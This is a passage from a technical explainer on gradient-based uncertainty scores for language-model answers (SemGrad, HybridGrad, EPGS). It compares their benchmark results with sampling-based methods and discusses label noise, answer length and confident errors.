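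A more informative ablation would rescale the weights to add up to one within each answer. The rescaled weights would still shift the emphasis from "It" to "Canberra", but an answer would no longer score higher just because all its entropies were higher. If the AUROC stayed the same after rescaling, the benefit of weighting would come from emphasising the right tokens.

### The choice of norm

The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is the main alternative to the L1 norm. It gives more weight to large entries than the L1 norm does. A gradient of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has an L1 norm of 0.8 and an L2 norm of 0.4, while (0.6, 0, 0, 0) has an L1 and L2 norm of 0.6, so the two norms rank these gradients in opposite orders.

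The choice of norm hardly matters in practice. Li and colleagues found L1 slightly better but called the difference negligible. Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.694 with either norm, according to the PaperNotes summary.

### ParaGrad and HybridGrad

ParaGrad applies the same entropy-weighted sum to the model's weights:

ParaGrad = (1/|W|) ‖∇_W Σ_t ω_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)‖₁

The definition allows W to include all the model's weights. The experiments use only the output matrix, which requires less computation, so |W| is the number of entries in that matrix.

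HybridGrad combines the two scores, with the aim of relying more on ParaGrad for questions with a single answer and more on SemGrad for questions with several valid answers. It uses the mean token entropy of the answer to decide how much weight each score gets:

HybridGrad = (1 − e^(−ω̄)) × SemGrad + e^(−ω̄) × ParaGrad

where ω̄ = (1/T) Σ_t ω_t and T is the number of tokens in the answer.

| Mean entropy ω̄, in nats | Weight on ParaGrad | Weight on SemGrad |
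|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0.24 ("It's Canberra.") | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| 0.69 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.865 |

A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would multiply every SemGrad score by 1.44 and leave the ranking of the scores unchanged, but they would change HybridGrad's mixture. For example, an answer with a mean entropy of 1 nat would have 1.44 bits, and ParaGrad's weight would be 0.237 instead of 0.368.

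The paper treats ω̄ as an approximation to the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. The exact entropy is the sum of the token entropies, averaged over every answer the model could give. ω̄ is the mean token entropy of the greedy answer alone, so it also depends on how the model words that answer. If the model had replied with the single token "Canberra", at the same entropy of 0.61, ParaGrad's weight would have been 0.54. The three low-entropy tokens in "It's Canberra." raise the weight to 0.79, even though the model is no more certain about the city.

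Averaging also hides how the entropy is distributed across tokens. An answer with token entropies of 1.2, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean as one with 0.3 at each of four tokens, so both get the same mixture. Using the maximum instead of the mean would distinguish them. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) leaves open which kind of sentence is more reliable.

To support their choice, Li and colleagues plotted ω̄ for Llama's answers. Most answers on SciQ and TriviaQA had low mean entropy, while the values on TruthfulQA were more spread out, as expected if ω̄ reflects how many valid answers a question has. But ω̄ is also high when the model is guessing, as on the STARD10 question. HybridGrad then relies on SemGrad for both that question and the river question, which is reasonable only if SemGrad can distinguish them.

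### Two scores on different scales

The weights on ParaGrad and SemGrad describe their contributions to HybridGrad only if the two scores have similar sizes. From the output-layer formula, ParaGrad for a one-token answer is

2ω(1 − p) × (mean absolute entry of h) / V

where h is the final hidden state and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has 128,256. With p = 0.7, ω = 0.61 and a mean absolute entry of 1, ParaGrad is about 0.000003. SemGrad is an average over hidden-state entries, so it has no such division by the vocabulary size.

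If SemGrad were 0.001 for an answer with ω̄ = 0.24, the SemGrad part of the sum would be 0.00021 and the ParaGrad part about 0.000002. ParaGrad would contribute only 1% of the score despite having 79% of the weight. HybridGrad would then almost equal (1 − e^(−ω̄)) × SemGrad, where the first factor increases with mean entropy. Any advantage over SemGrad would come mostly from that factor, which can be computed without a parameter gradient. The value of 0.001 is an assumption, but anyone using HybridGrad can check the actual sizes.

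Li and colleagues examine the balance by adding two coefficients:

(1 − α) × SemGrad + β × α × ParaGrad, with α = e^(−ω̄/τ)

The coefficient β corrects for the difference in size, and τ controls how quickly the mixture shifts towards SemGrad as entropy rises. At ω̄ = 0.5, ParaGrad's weight α is 0.607 with τ = 1, 0.007 with τ = 0.1 and 0.951 with τ = 10. Setting both β and τ to 1 gives the original formula.

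In the paper's tests, a very small τ made HybridGrad perform like SemGrad, while a larger τ or β brought it closer to ParaGrad. On SciQ, a suitable combination did better than either score alone. Finding the best values of τ and β for a new model requires labelled answers, which the original formula does not need.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that averaging several uncertainty scores can improve error prediction, even without a rule for switching between them. Showing that the entropy rule itself is useful would therefore require comparing HybridGrad with a fixed mixture of its two parts, after putting them on the same scale.

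### From a ranking to a decision

SemGrad only ranks answers, so a score of 0.29 does not mean a 29% chance of being wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) explains that measuring calibration requires values between 0 and 1 that we can read as probabilities.

Labelled answers make it possible to convert a score into an estimated error probability. If 60 of 200 labelled answers with scores between 0.25 and 0.35 are wrong, a new answer in that range has an estimated 30% chance of being wrong. A program that only has to accept or reject answers can instead use a single cut-off, such as one that catches 80% of the wrong answers in the labelled set.

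Bakman and colleagues tested how well such cut-offs work on new questions. They set cut-offs for 19 uncertainty methods, excluding SemGrad, on 500 labelled questions and applied them to 1,000 others from TriviaQA. For Llama 3 8B, the table shows the average gap between the intended and actual share of wrong answers caught, over all targets from 0 to 100%. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

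| Score | Cut-off set on TriviaQA | Cut-off set on Natural Questions | Cut-off set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Self-Detection, which compares answers to paraphrased questions | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.113 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE, which compares the hidden states of several answers | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

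With a cut-off set on the same dataset, most scores come close to the target. With a cut-off set on mathematical problems, INSIDE misses the target by almost 30 percentage points on average, so a program meant to catch 80% of errors might catch only half. SemGrad may have a similar problem because it adds up gradients over the whole answer without dividing by length, so a cut-off set on one-word answers may be too strict for full sentences.

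Prompts can also affect a score. Bakman and colleagues found that an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made many scores worse at predicting errors, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. SemGrad also relies on token probabilities, so a change to the system prompt is a good reason to retest the cut-off.

### Long answers

Li and colleagues designed SemGrad for short answers and expect it to perform worse on long ones, where many correct or uninformative tokens may dilute the signal from a wrong one. For example, suppose a wrong token adds 0.3 to one entry of the gradient, and 200 other tokens each add 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the 200 contributions typically sum to about 0.14 in size, and the wrong token adds about twice that. If the signs are all the same, the contributions sum to 2.0 in size, and the wrong token changes the total by only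 15%. A long correct answer could then score higher than a short wrong one.

They suggest splitting a long answer into separate claims and scoring each one. A simple version would restrict the sum in the formula to the tokens of one claim and run a backward pass for each claim. Each score would then take the text before the claim as given. If an answer begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model may be very certain of the next sentence only because it follows from the first. Turning each claim into a new question would avoid this, but the model would have to generate another answer for every claim.

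Splitting the answer does not guarantee a useful ranking. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks with long outputs where each part has one correct value, such as the entries of a matrix product. Scores based on token probabilities often failed to separate correct entries from incorrect ones, even when they could do so for whole lines. Earlier errors also made later ones more likely.

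They distinguish two versions of AUROC for such tasks. One pools the parts of all outputs, and the other compares only parts of the same output. A score can do well on the pooled version by giving higher values to hard questions, without identifying which part of an answer is wrong. This could easily happen with SemGrad, because it would take the gradients for all the claims in an answer at the same hidden states.

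## How accurate is it compared with sampling several answers?

*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings* compares SemGrad, which uses one answer and a backward pass, with eleven other uncertainty scores on questions with short answers. HybridGrad, which combines SemGrad and ParaGrad, has the highest average AUROC for predicting mistakes. Nearly all of its lead over the best sampling-based method comes from one dataset, TruthfulQA.

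### The experiments

Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B each answered 1,000 questions from SciQ, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA using greedy decoding. Li and colleagues labelled the answers right or wrong with BEM, a BERT model that classifies whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) introduced BEM and found that it generalised well to new question-answering systems and new questions.

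Eight of the eleven baselines rely on sampling. SAR uses five samples per question, and the other seven use ten. The remaining three baselines are P(True), the adapted ExGrad and G-NLL.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAR, which samples several answers and applies TokenSAR's weights to their tokens. It then raises the probability of answers that resemble other probable answers, and averages the resulting negative log-probabilities.

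Semantic density (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) measures confidence in an answer by comparing it with each sampled answer. Each pair scores 1 if the two answers are equivalent, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other. The confidence is the average of these scores, weighted by the samples' probabilities.

G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives it from scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to the outcome. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, the expected penalty is the entropy of the whole distribution, which one can only estimate by sampling. If the penalty is 0 for the most probable answer and 1 for any other, the expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of the most probable answer. For a model that gives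 "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the first expected penalty is 0.33 and the second is 0.1.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer, but it usually comes close. In a simulation with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy decoding was highly likely to estimate the second measure accurately, whereas estimates of the entropy varied widely even with several samples.

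### Results by dataset

The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. Length-normalised entropy is the average negative log-probability per token over ten samples.

| Score | Samples | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.631 | 0.694 |
| Semantic density | 10 | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.595 | 0.696 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 10 | 0.721 | 0.829 | 0.648 | 0.733 |
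| SAR | 5 | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| G-NLL | none | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| ParaGrad | none | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| SemGrad | none | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| HybridGrad | none | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.766 |

HybridGrad is 0.013 ahead of SAR overall, and TruthfulQA accounts for 0.012 of that. Averaged over only SciQ and TriviaQA, HybridGrad scores 0.796, SAR 0.795, G-NLL 0.794 and SemGrad 0.785. G-NLL beats SemGrad on five of the six model-dataset pairs, all except Llama on SciQ. So for factual questions with a single answer, SemGrad's backward pass does not improve on G-NLL, which the model computes anyway while answering.

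On TruthfulQA, SemGrad beats all eleven baselines for every model. Its lead over SAR is 0.011 for Qwen, 0.037 for Mistral and 0.050 for Llama. Li and colleagues report an average lead over ExGrad of 0.068, but the values in their table give 0.062.

SemGrad does less well than one might expect from *ESI*, which used actual paraphrases and beat SAR on all three datasets. SemGrad beats SAR by 0.033 on TruthfulQA, close to *ESI*'s 0.036, but trails SAR by 0.004 on SciQ and 0.016 on TriviaQA. This comparison is rough because the two papers tested different models. The gradient may lose some of the information in real paraphrases, for example by also responding to changes of meaning. A direct test would be easy because the two papers share a first author, but *ESI* is not among the eleven baselines.

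### Could the differences be due to chance?

An AUROC on TruthfulQA has a standard error of about 0.018 if half the answers are right, and this barely changes if a third or two thirds are right. The standard error of the difference between two AUROCs on the same answers depends on how strongly their errors correlate. It is also 0.018 at a correlation of 0.5 and falls to 0.011 at 0.8.

With the more cautious standard error of 0.018, SemGrad's lead over SAR is 2.8 standard errors for Llama, 2.1 for Mistral and 0.6 for Qwen. Averaging over the models reduces the error, but their results are not independent because all three answered the same 817 questions. The standard error of the average lead is therefore between 0.010 and 0.018, which makes the average lead of 0.033 between 1.8 and 3.1 standard errors. This lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

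SemGrad's deficit on TriviaQA is better established than its lead on TruthfulQA. The deficit is only half as large, but the standard error on TriviaQA is about 0.004. On SciQ, the standard error for a single AUROC is about 0.015, so the differences among SAR, G-NLL and the three gradient scores mean little.

The choice of settings may also favour SemGrad slightly. Li and colleagues ran the baselines mostly with the settings from the papers that introduced them. For SemGrad, they compared norms, token weights and layers in ablations, and they do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose among them. The effect is probably small, since the default layers are chosen using the Semantic Preservation Score, which uses no correctness labels.

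### The size of the gain in practice

Li and colleagues also report the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which better matches how a program would use an uncertainty score. The program might answer only the questions with the lowest uncertainty. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

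In the AUROC example, the three right answers have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the answers from least to most uncertain gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is their average, 0.197. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong.

| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 0.221 | 0.182 | 0.482 |
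| G-NLL | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.516 |
| ParaGrad | 0.220 | 0.178 | 0.486 |
| SemGrad | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.462 |
| HybridGrad | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.462 |

As with AUROC, SemGrad and SAR perform almost equally on SciQ and TriviaQA, and SemGrad does better on TruthfulQA. That gain is modest in practice, as an average of 46% of the accepted answers are wrong with SemGrad, compared with 48% with SAR.

These figures are high because the models do badly on TruthfulQA. A score that ranks answers at random has an AURC about equal to the model's error rate. For Qwen, P(True) is close to random, with an AUROC of 0.492, and its AURC is 0.572, so BEM must have marked roughly 57% of Qwen's answers as wrong. Neither SemGrad nor SAR can make a model with that error rate reliable, but either can help a program decide which answers to check first.

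### Are the sampling-based baselines at their best?

Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly in these experiments. Length-normalised entropy, which ignores meaning, beats it in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Kuhn and colleagues found the opposite on TriviaQA with OPT, an older model with 30 billion parameters.

Other studies suggest that results for the simpler baseline, length-normalised entropy, vary more between studies than those for semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with ten samples at the same temperature, but used a language model to judge correctness. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.832, almost the same as Li and colleagues' 0.831, but length-normalised entropy had only 0.636, compared with their 0.845.

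The format of the answers may explain this gap. When the same study added five example answers to the prompt, the score for length-normalised entropy on Llama rose from 0.617 to 0.759, averaged over three datasets, while the score for semantic entropy rose only from 0.760 to 0.773. Examples make the answers more uniform, so the clustering step has less variation in wording to remove. If Li and colleagues' prompt produced short, uniform answers, semantic entropy would have had little advantage over length-normalised entropy.

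Semantic entropy also has two weaknesses that could make it less accurate than simpler scores. First, as Qiu and Miikkulainen point out, it gives one score to the question rather than a score to each answer. If six of ten samples are "Canberra" and four are "Sydney", the score is the same whichever answer the user receives. Second, with ten samples per question, many questions tie at exactly zero because all their samples have the same meaning.

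Suppose the score is zero for 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, both score zero in 28% of the pairs, and each tie counts as half. In another 12%, the wrong answer scores zero and the right one scores above zero, so the method ranks them in the wrong order. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.74, however well the method ranks the remaining pairs. Scores computed from log-probabilities or gradients almost never tie.

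Duan and colleagues also found that semantic entropy scored lower than a simpler measure. Across four chat models and two datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.653, compared with 0.675 for predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers. SAR scored 0.724. Most of its advantage came from comparing the samples with one another, since that step alone gave 0.727 and the token weights alone gave 0.678. SAR used five samples in those tests and in Li and colleagues' tests, so more samples might improve its score.

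Larger models could also change the ranking. Kuhn and colleagues report that the advantage of semantic entropy grows with model size. Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with length-normalised semantic entropy, which divides each sample's log-probability by its length before clustering. On short answers from an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, G-NLL scored higher, at 0.722 against 0.709 with a language model as judge. With 70 billion parameters, G-NLL scored slightly lower, at 0.699 against 0.709. SemGrad's results only cover models of up to 12 billion parameters.

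Plain likelihood is sometimes less accurate than sampling in small models. In one benchmark with Llama 3.2 1B, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.618 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.796 for SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples. Li and colleagues did not include SelfCheckGPT among their baselines.

HybridGrad has the best average here, but so did semantic entropy, SAR, semantic density and G-NLL in the papers that introduced them. In Li and colleagues' tests, semantic density falls below length-normalised entropy. New methods tend to do well in their developers' own experiments, even those done in good faith, because the developers choose the models, prompts and datasets. An independent test of SemGrad would therefore add a lot, but no other team appears to have published one or used SemGrad as a baseline.

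### Why TruthfulQA is hard to interpret

Li and colleagues attribute SemGrad's advantage on TruthfulQA to questions with several valid answers, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" A model could correctly say that nothing happens, or that the seeds pass through the digestive system. As in the European rivers example, a score based on likelihood could wrongly flag a correct answer as uncertain.

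*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the dataset mainly to measure imitative falsehoods, which are false claims that models pick up from human writing. According to the paper, these are unlikely to disappear as models get larger. For example, a model's training data may often repeat the claim that swallowed seeds grow in the stomach. If the model gives this answer with a high probability, a score based on likelihood rates the answer as reliable.

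SemGrad could therefore achieve a higher AUROC in two ways. It might give lower scores to right answers that share their probability with other right answers, as the theory predicts. Or it might give higher scores to popular misconceptions, perhaps because the truth competes with them inside the model, as Grünefeld and colleagues suggest for their own gradient score.

A comparison with ParaGrad suggests that allowing for valid alternatives explains only part of SemGrad's advantage. On TruthfulQA, SemGrad scores 0.097 higher than G-NLL, which uses plain likelihood. ParaGrad scores 0.064 higher than G-NLL, about two thirds of that improvement, without using a hidden-state gradient or being able to distinguish valid alternatives from wrong ones. Only the remaining 0.033 could come from tolerating several valid answers at the level of meaning.

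The results on the other datasets also count slightly against the theory. If the hidden-state gradient ignores differences in wording, SemGrad should have some advantage over G-NLL even on TriviaQA, but it scores 0.013 lower. TriviaQA's very short answers may leave too little room for different wordings.

A dataset whose questions have several valid answers, but which doesn't emphasize misconceptions, would help to separate the explanations. AmbigQA is an obvious candidate. *ESI* beat SAR by about as much there as on TruthfulQA, so a stability score can do well without misconceptions. Li and colleagues did not test SemGrad on AmbigQA. They could also group the TruthfulQA questions by the number of distinct valid answers and compare the AUROC in each group.

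### Errors in the correctness labels

All these values also depend on BEM's labels. If the labels contain random errors, the AUROC moves towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives a formula for labels that are each wrong with probability p:

AUROC with noisy labels = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p

This holds when right and wrong answers are about equally common. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.703 appears as 0.662 and one of 0.670 appears as 0.636. The gap shrinks from 0.033 to 0.026, but the order stays the same.

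Labelling errors that depend on the answer are more serious, because they can change how the methods rank. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that AUROC becomes biased if labelling errors correlate with the uncertainty score. Its main example is answer length. Many studies have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which combine to an F1 score of 0.29. That is below the usual thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, so ROUGE-L labels the correct answer as wrong. Longer answers also tend to have lower log-probabilities, so G-NLL rates them as more uncertain and is credited with detecting an error in a correct answer.

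Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven methods of labelling whether an answer is correct. Answer length was a competitive uncertainty score when the labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers, the language-model judges also agreed with human annotators more closely than the other labelling methods did.

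*The Illusion of Progress* found a similar difference between the two kinds of label. On a sample of 200 answers that included many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, chance-corrected agreement with humans was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a length-normalised likelihood, from 0.852 to 0.584.

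The choice of labels matters most when two methods have similar scores. Aichberger and colleagues labelled their short answers in two ways, by word overlap and with a language model as judge. Averaged over six models, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.826 with the overlap labels and 0.720 with the judge's labels. Discrete semantic entropy had 0.807 and 0.709, so G-NLL's lead dropped from 0.019 to 0.011.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* estimates that relying on one judge can give an AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that averaging over four judges roughly halves it. SemGrad's lead over SAR on TruthfulQA is smaller than 0.04, though some of this variation would affect both scores equally. When the same study deliberately picked the most favourable labels for each method, G-NLL was among the top three methods in 69% of cases instead of 38%, and semantic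 entropy in 33% instead of 13%.

It is unclear how biased BEM is, since Santilli and colleagues did not include it among the seven labelling methods they tested. BEM is trained specifically to compare answers, so it may behave more like AlignScore, a trained judge that showed no length bias in their tests, than like word overlap. Open-ended questions are probably the hardest for it, because no list of references can cover every valid answer. If BEM rejects an unusual but correct answer, scores that penalise improbable answers look more accurate than they are. This error would favour G-NLL over SemGrad, so SemGrad's true advantage on TruthfulQA could be larger than reported.

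Li and colleagues checked their labels by having DeepSeek judge the same Llama answers. They report that the rankings were highly consistent with those from BEM and that their methods stayed ahead. A quirk of BEM is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But the check covers only Llama, the model on which their methods have the largest lead over SAR on TruthfulQA. On Qwen, the lead is 0.011, and a modest change in the labels could reverse it.

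### Answer length as a rival explanation

Even with perfect labels, answer length can predict mistakes, for instance if a model gives longer answers when it lacks a definite fact. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* averaged over several judges and still found length among the top three uncertainty scores in 31% of cases, compared with 13% for SAR. But length ranked last under Santilli and colleagues' judges, so how well it predicts mistakes seems to depend on the models and questions.

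Length may matter especially on TruthfulQA, where some questions can be answered in a single word and others need an explanation. G-NLL adds up the negative log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, so it tends to rise with length. It beats length-normalised entropy on SciQ and TriviaQA but is 0.043 behind on TruthfulQA. Part of G-NLL's poor result there could come from its sensitivity to length rather than from questions having several valid answers, although length-normalised entropy also differs from G-NLL in using sampled answers.

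SemGrad also sums over tokens, but their gradients can cancel, so it is hard to predict how its score depends on answer length. Li and colleagues don't report the correlation between SemGrad and the number of tokens, or the AUROC of the number of tokens alone. Together these would show whether length contributes to SemGrad's advantage, and anyone who reruns their code could compute both from the same answers.

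## Can gradients expose answers that are wrong but confident?

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high probability and repeats across samples. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, semantic entropy and SemGrad both tend to give the answer a low uncertainty score. Semantic entropy is low because the samples agree, and SemGrad is low because the gradient approaches zero as the answer's probability approaches 1.

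Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), presented at the same 2026 conference, is meant to catch confident errors. It adds noise to the question and measures how the parameter gradient changes. It detects these errors better than chance, but the published tests don't show that its performance comes from the noise.

### How common are confident errors?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. The table shows how well three scores separated each kind of error from right answers. It gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets (SciQ and TriviaQA).

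| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy can fall below 0.5 here because some right answers vary between samples, while these errors do not.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as confident if at least two of three sampled answers agree. By that standard, 59–77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors and 62–67% of Llama 3.1 8B's were confident. In one example, all three samples gave baseball as the sport of the footballer Masahito Noto. Two matching samples out of three are weak evidence of confidence, so a stricter test would count fewer errors as confident.

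Confident errors also have more than one cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that some come from training data, which inevitably contain errors and half-truths. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge, and *HACK* (2025) reports that such errors persist in larger and instruction-tuned models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that errors that persist when the prompt varies are harder to correct than other errors, and harder to detect by asking the model to express uncertainty. A method could therefore catch one kind of confident error and miss another.

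### How EPGS works

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, compute the score in four steps:

1. Let the model answer the question, and use a named-entity recogniser (a small model that finds names in text) to pick out the main entity, such as "Christopher Nolan" in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the entity's negative log-probability with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, ignoring all other tokens in the answer.
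3. Add random Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and compute the gradient again for the same entity. Call this *g′*.
4. Multiply the length of the clean gradient by one minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

EPGS = ‖g‖₂ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

Unlike SemGrad, EPGS takes gradients with respect to weights. It changes the input vectors directly instead of differentiating with respect to them.

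Three invented cases with two weights show how the formula behaves.

| Clean gradient g | Noisy gradient g′ | ‖g‖₂ | Cosine | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (0.03, 0.04) | (−4, 3) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the third case, noise makes the gradient 100 times as long, but the score is the lowest of the three because the clean gradient is so short.

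### Flat facts and sharp errors

EPGS relies on the shape of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the answer as a function of the weights. The gradient is zero at both flat and sharp minima, but it grows faster as the weights move away from a sharp one. For example, with a single weight *w*, the losses ½w² and 50w² both have a slope of zero at *w* = 0. At *w* = 0.1, the slope is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second.

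The Hessian of a network's loss is the table of all its second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, measures the curvature in the sharpest direction. Liew and colleagues suppose that a model learns a fact from many contexts and stores it redundantly, so small changes to the weights do little harm and the minimum is flat. They suppose that confident errors, which they call stubborn hallucinations, come from memorising sparse or noisy patterns and sit in sharp minima. Both kinds of answer can have high probability, but a disturbance should increase the gradient much more for the error.

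Computing the Hessian of a large model is impractical, so they replace the change in weights with noise in the input. Noise in the embeddings changes the hidden state h that enters the last block by some amount Δh. For a weight matrix W in that block, the weight change

ΔW = WΔh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

has the same effect on the matrix's output, because (ΔW)h = WΔh. Near a minimum, the gradient after a small weight change ν is approximately the Hessian times ν. This gives their theorem:

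‖g′‖₂ ≲ λ_max × ‖ν‖₂

The theorem assumes that the clean gradient *g* is zero, but the score includes the length of *g* as a factor, so every answer would score zero if the assumption held exactly. Liew and colleagues reply that a large change in the gradient will probably be at right angles to the clean gradient, which lowers the cosine. This explains the factor of one minus the cosine, but not the factor of ‖g‖₂. Since one minus the cosine is at most 2, EPGS cannot exceed 2‖g‖₂. A wrong answer with a probability close enough to 1 has a small gradient, so it gets a low score however sharp its minimum is.

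The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gradient. A sharp minimum allows a large gradient under noise but doesn't guarantee one, because the disturbance may point in a flat direction. The size of ν depends on how much the earlier layers amplify the noise, which can differ between questions.

Equal outputs also don't guarantee equal gradients. For one feed-forward matrix and a one-token answer, the gradient is ehᵀ, where e is the error signal and h is the hidden state. The cosine in the score is then cos(e, e′) × cos(h, h′), where e′ and h′ are the values after noise is added. If the noise rotates h by 60 degrees and leaves e unchanged, the cosine is 0.5. In that case the score reflects the movement of the hidden state, not curvature.

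### Are confident errors really sharper?

Liew and colleagues tested the hypothesis by estimating λ_max directly for 50 right answers and 50 confident errors from Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, all with a probability above 0.8. EPGS had a correlation of 0.855 with λ_max, and λ_max was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the right answers.

However, sharpness also depends on probability. In the toy model with "Paris" and "London", the slope of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, and the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p).

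| Probability of the answer | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Slope and curvature both fall as probability rises, so a gradient score and λ_max would correlate strongly even if facts and errors had minima of the same shape. If the facts had a typical probability of 0.98 and the errors 0.95, this difference alone would make the errors about 2.4 times as sharp. The check uses a probability cut-off of 0.8 but doesn't match facts and errors by probability above it, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

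One of the paper's ablations suggests that EPGS contains information beyond the factor 1 − p. Gradients at the output matrix also carry this factor, but when Liew and colleagues used them, the average AUROC over three models and four datasets was 0.617, compared with 0.806 for gradients at the last block. They attribute the poor result at the output matrix to saturated probabilities. The last block also did better than a middle block in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

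### Results on confident errors

The main experiments tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on trivia questions (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), Google search queries (Natural Questions) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The baselines were length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy, P(False), EigenScore and effective rank (the last two measure the geometry of hidden states).

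Liew and colleagues isolated confident errors by sampling five answers per question at temperature 1 and keeping the questions whose answers mostly agreed in meaning. They report results on these questions for the two Llama models on three datasets.

| Model and dataset | EPGS | Semantic entropy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 (semantic entropy) |
| Llama 2, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 (length-normalised entropy) |
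| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 (P(False)) |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 (discrete semantic entropy) |
| Llama 3, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 (discrete semantic entropy) |

EPGS has the highest value in every row. Its lead over the best baseline is more than 0.11 on SQuAD but less than 0.03 elsewhere. No single baseline is best in every row, so EPGS's average lead over any one baseline chosen in advance is larger than its average lead over the best baseline in each row.

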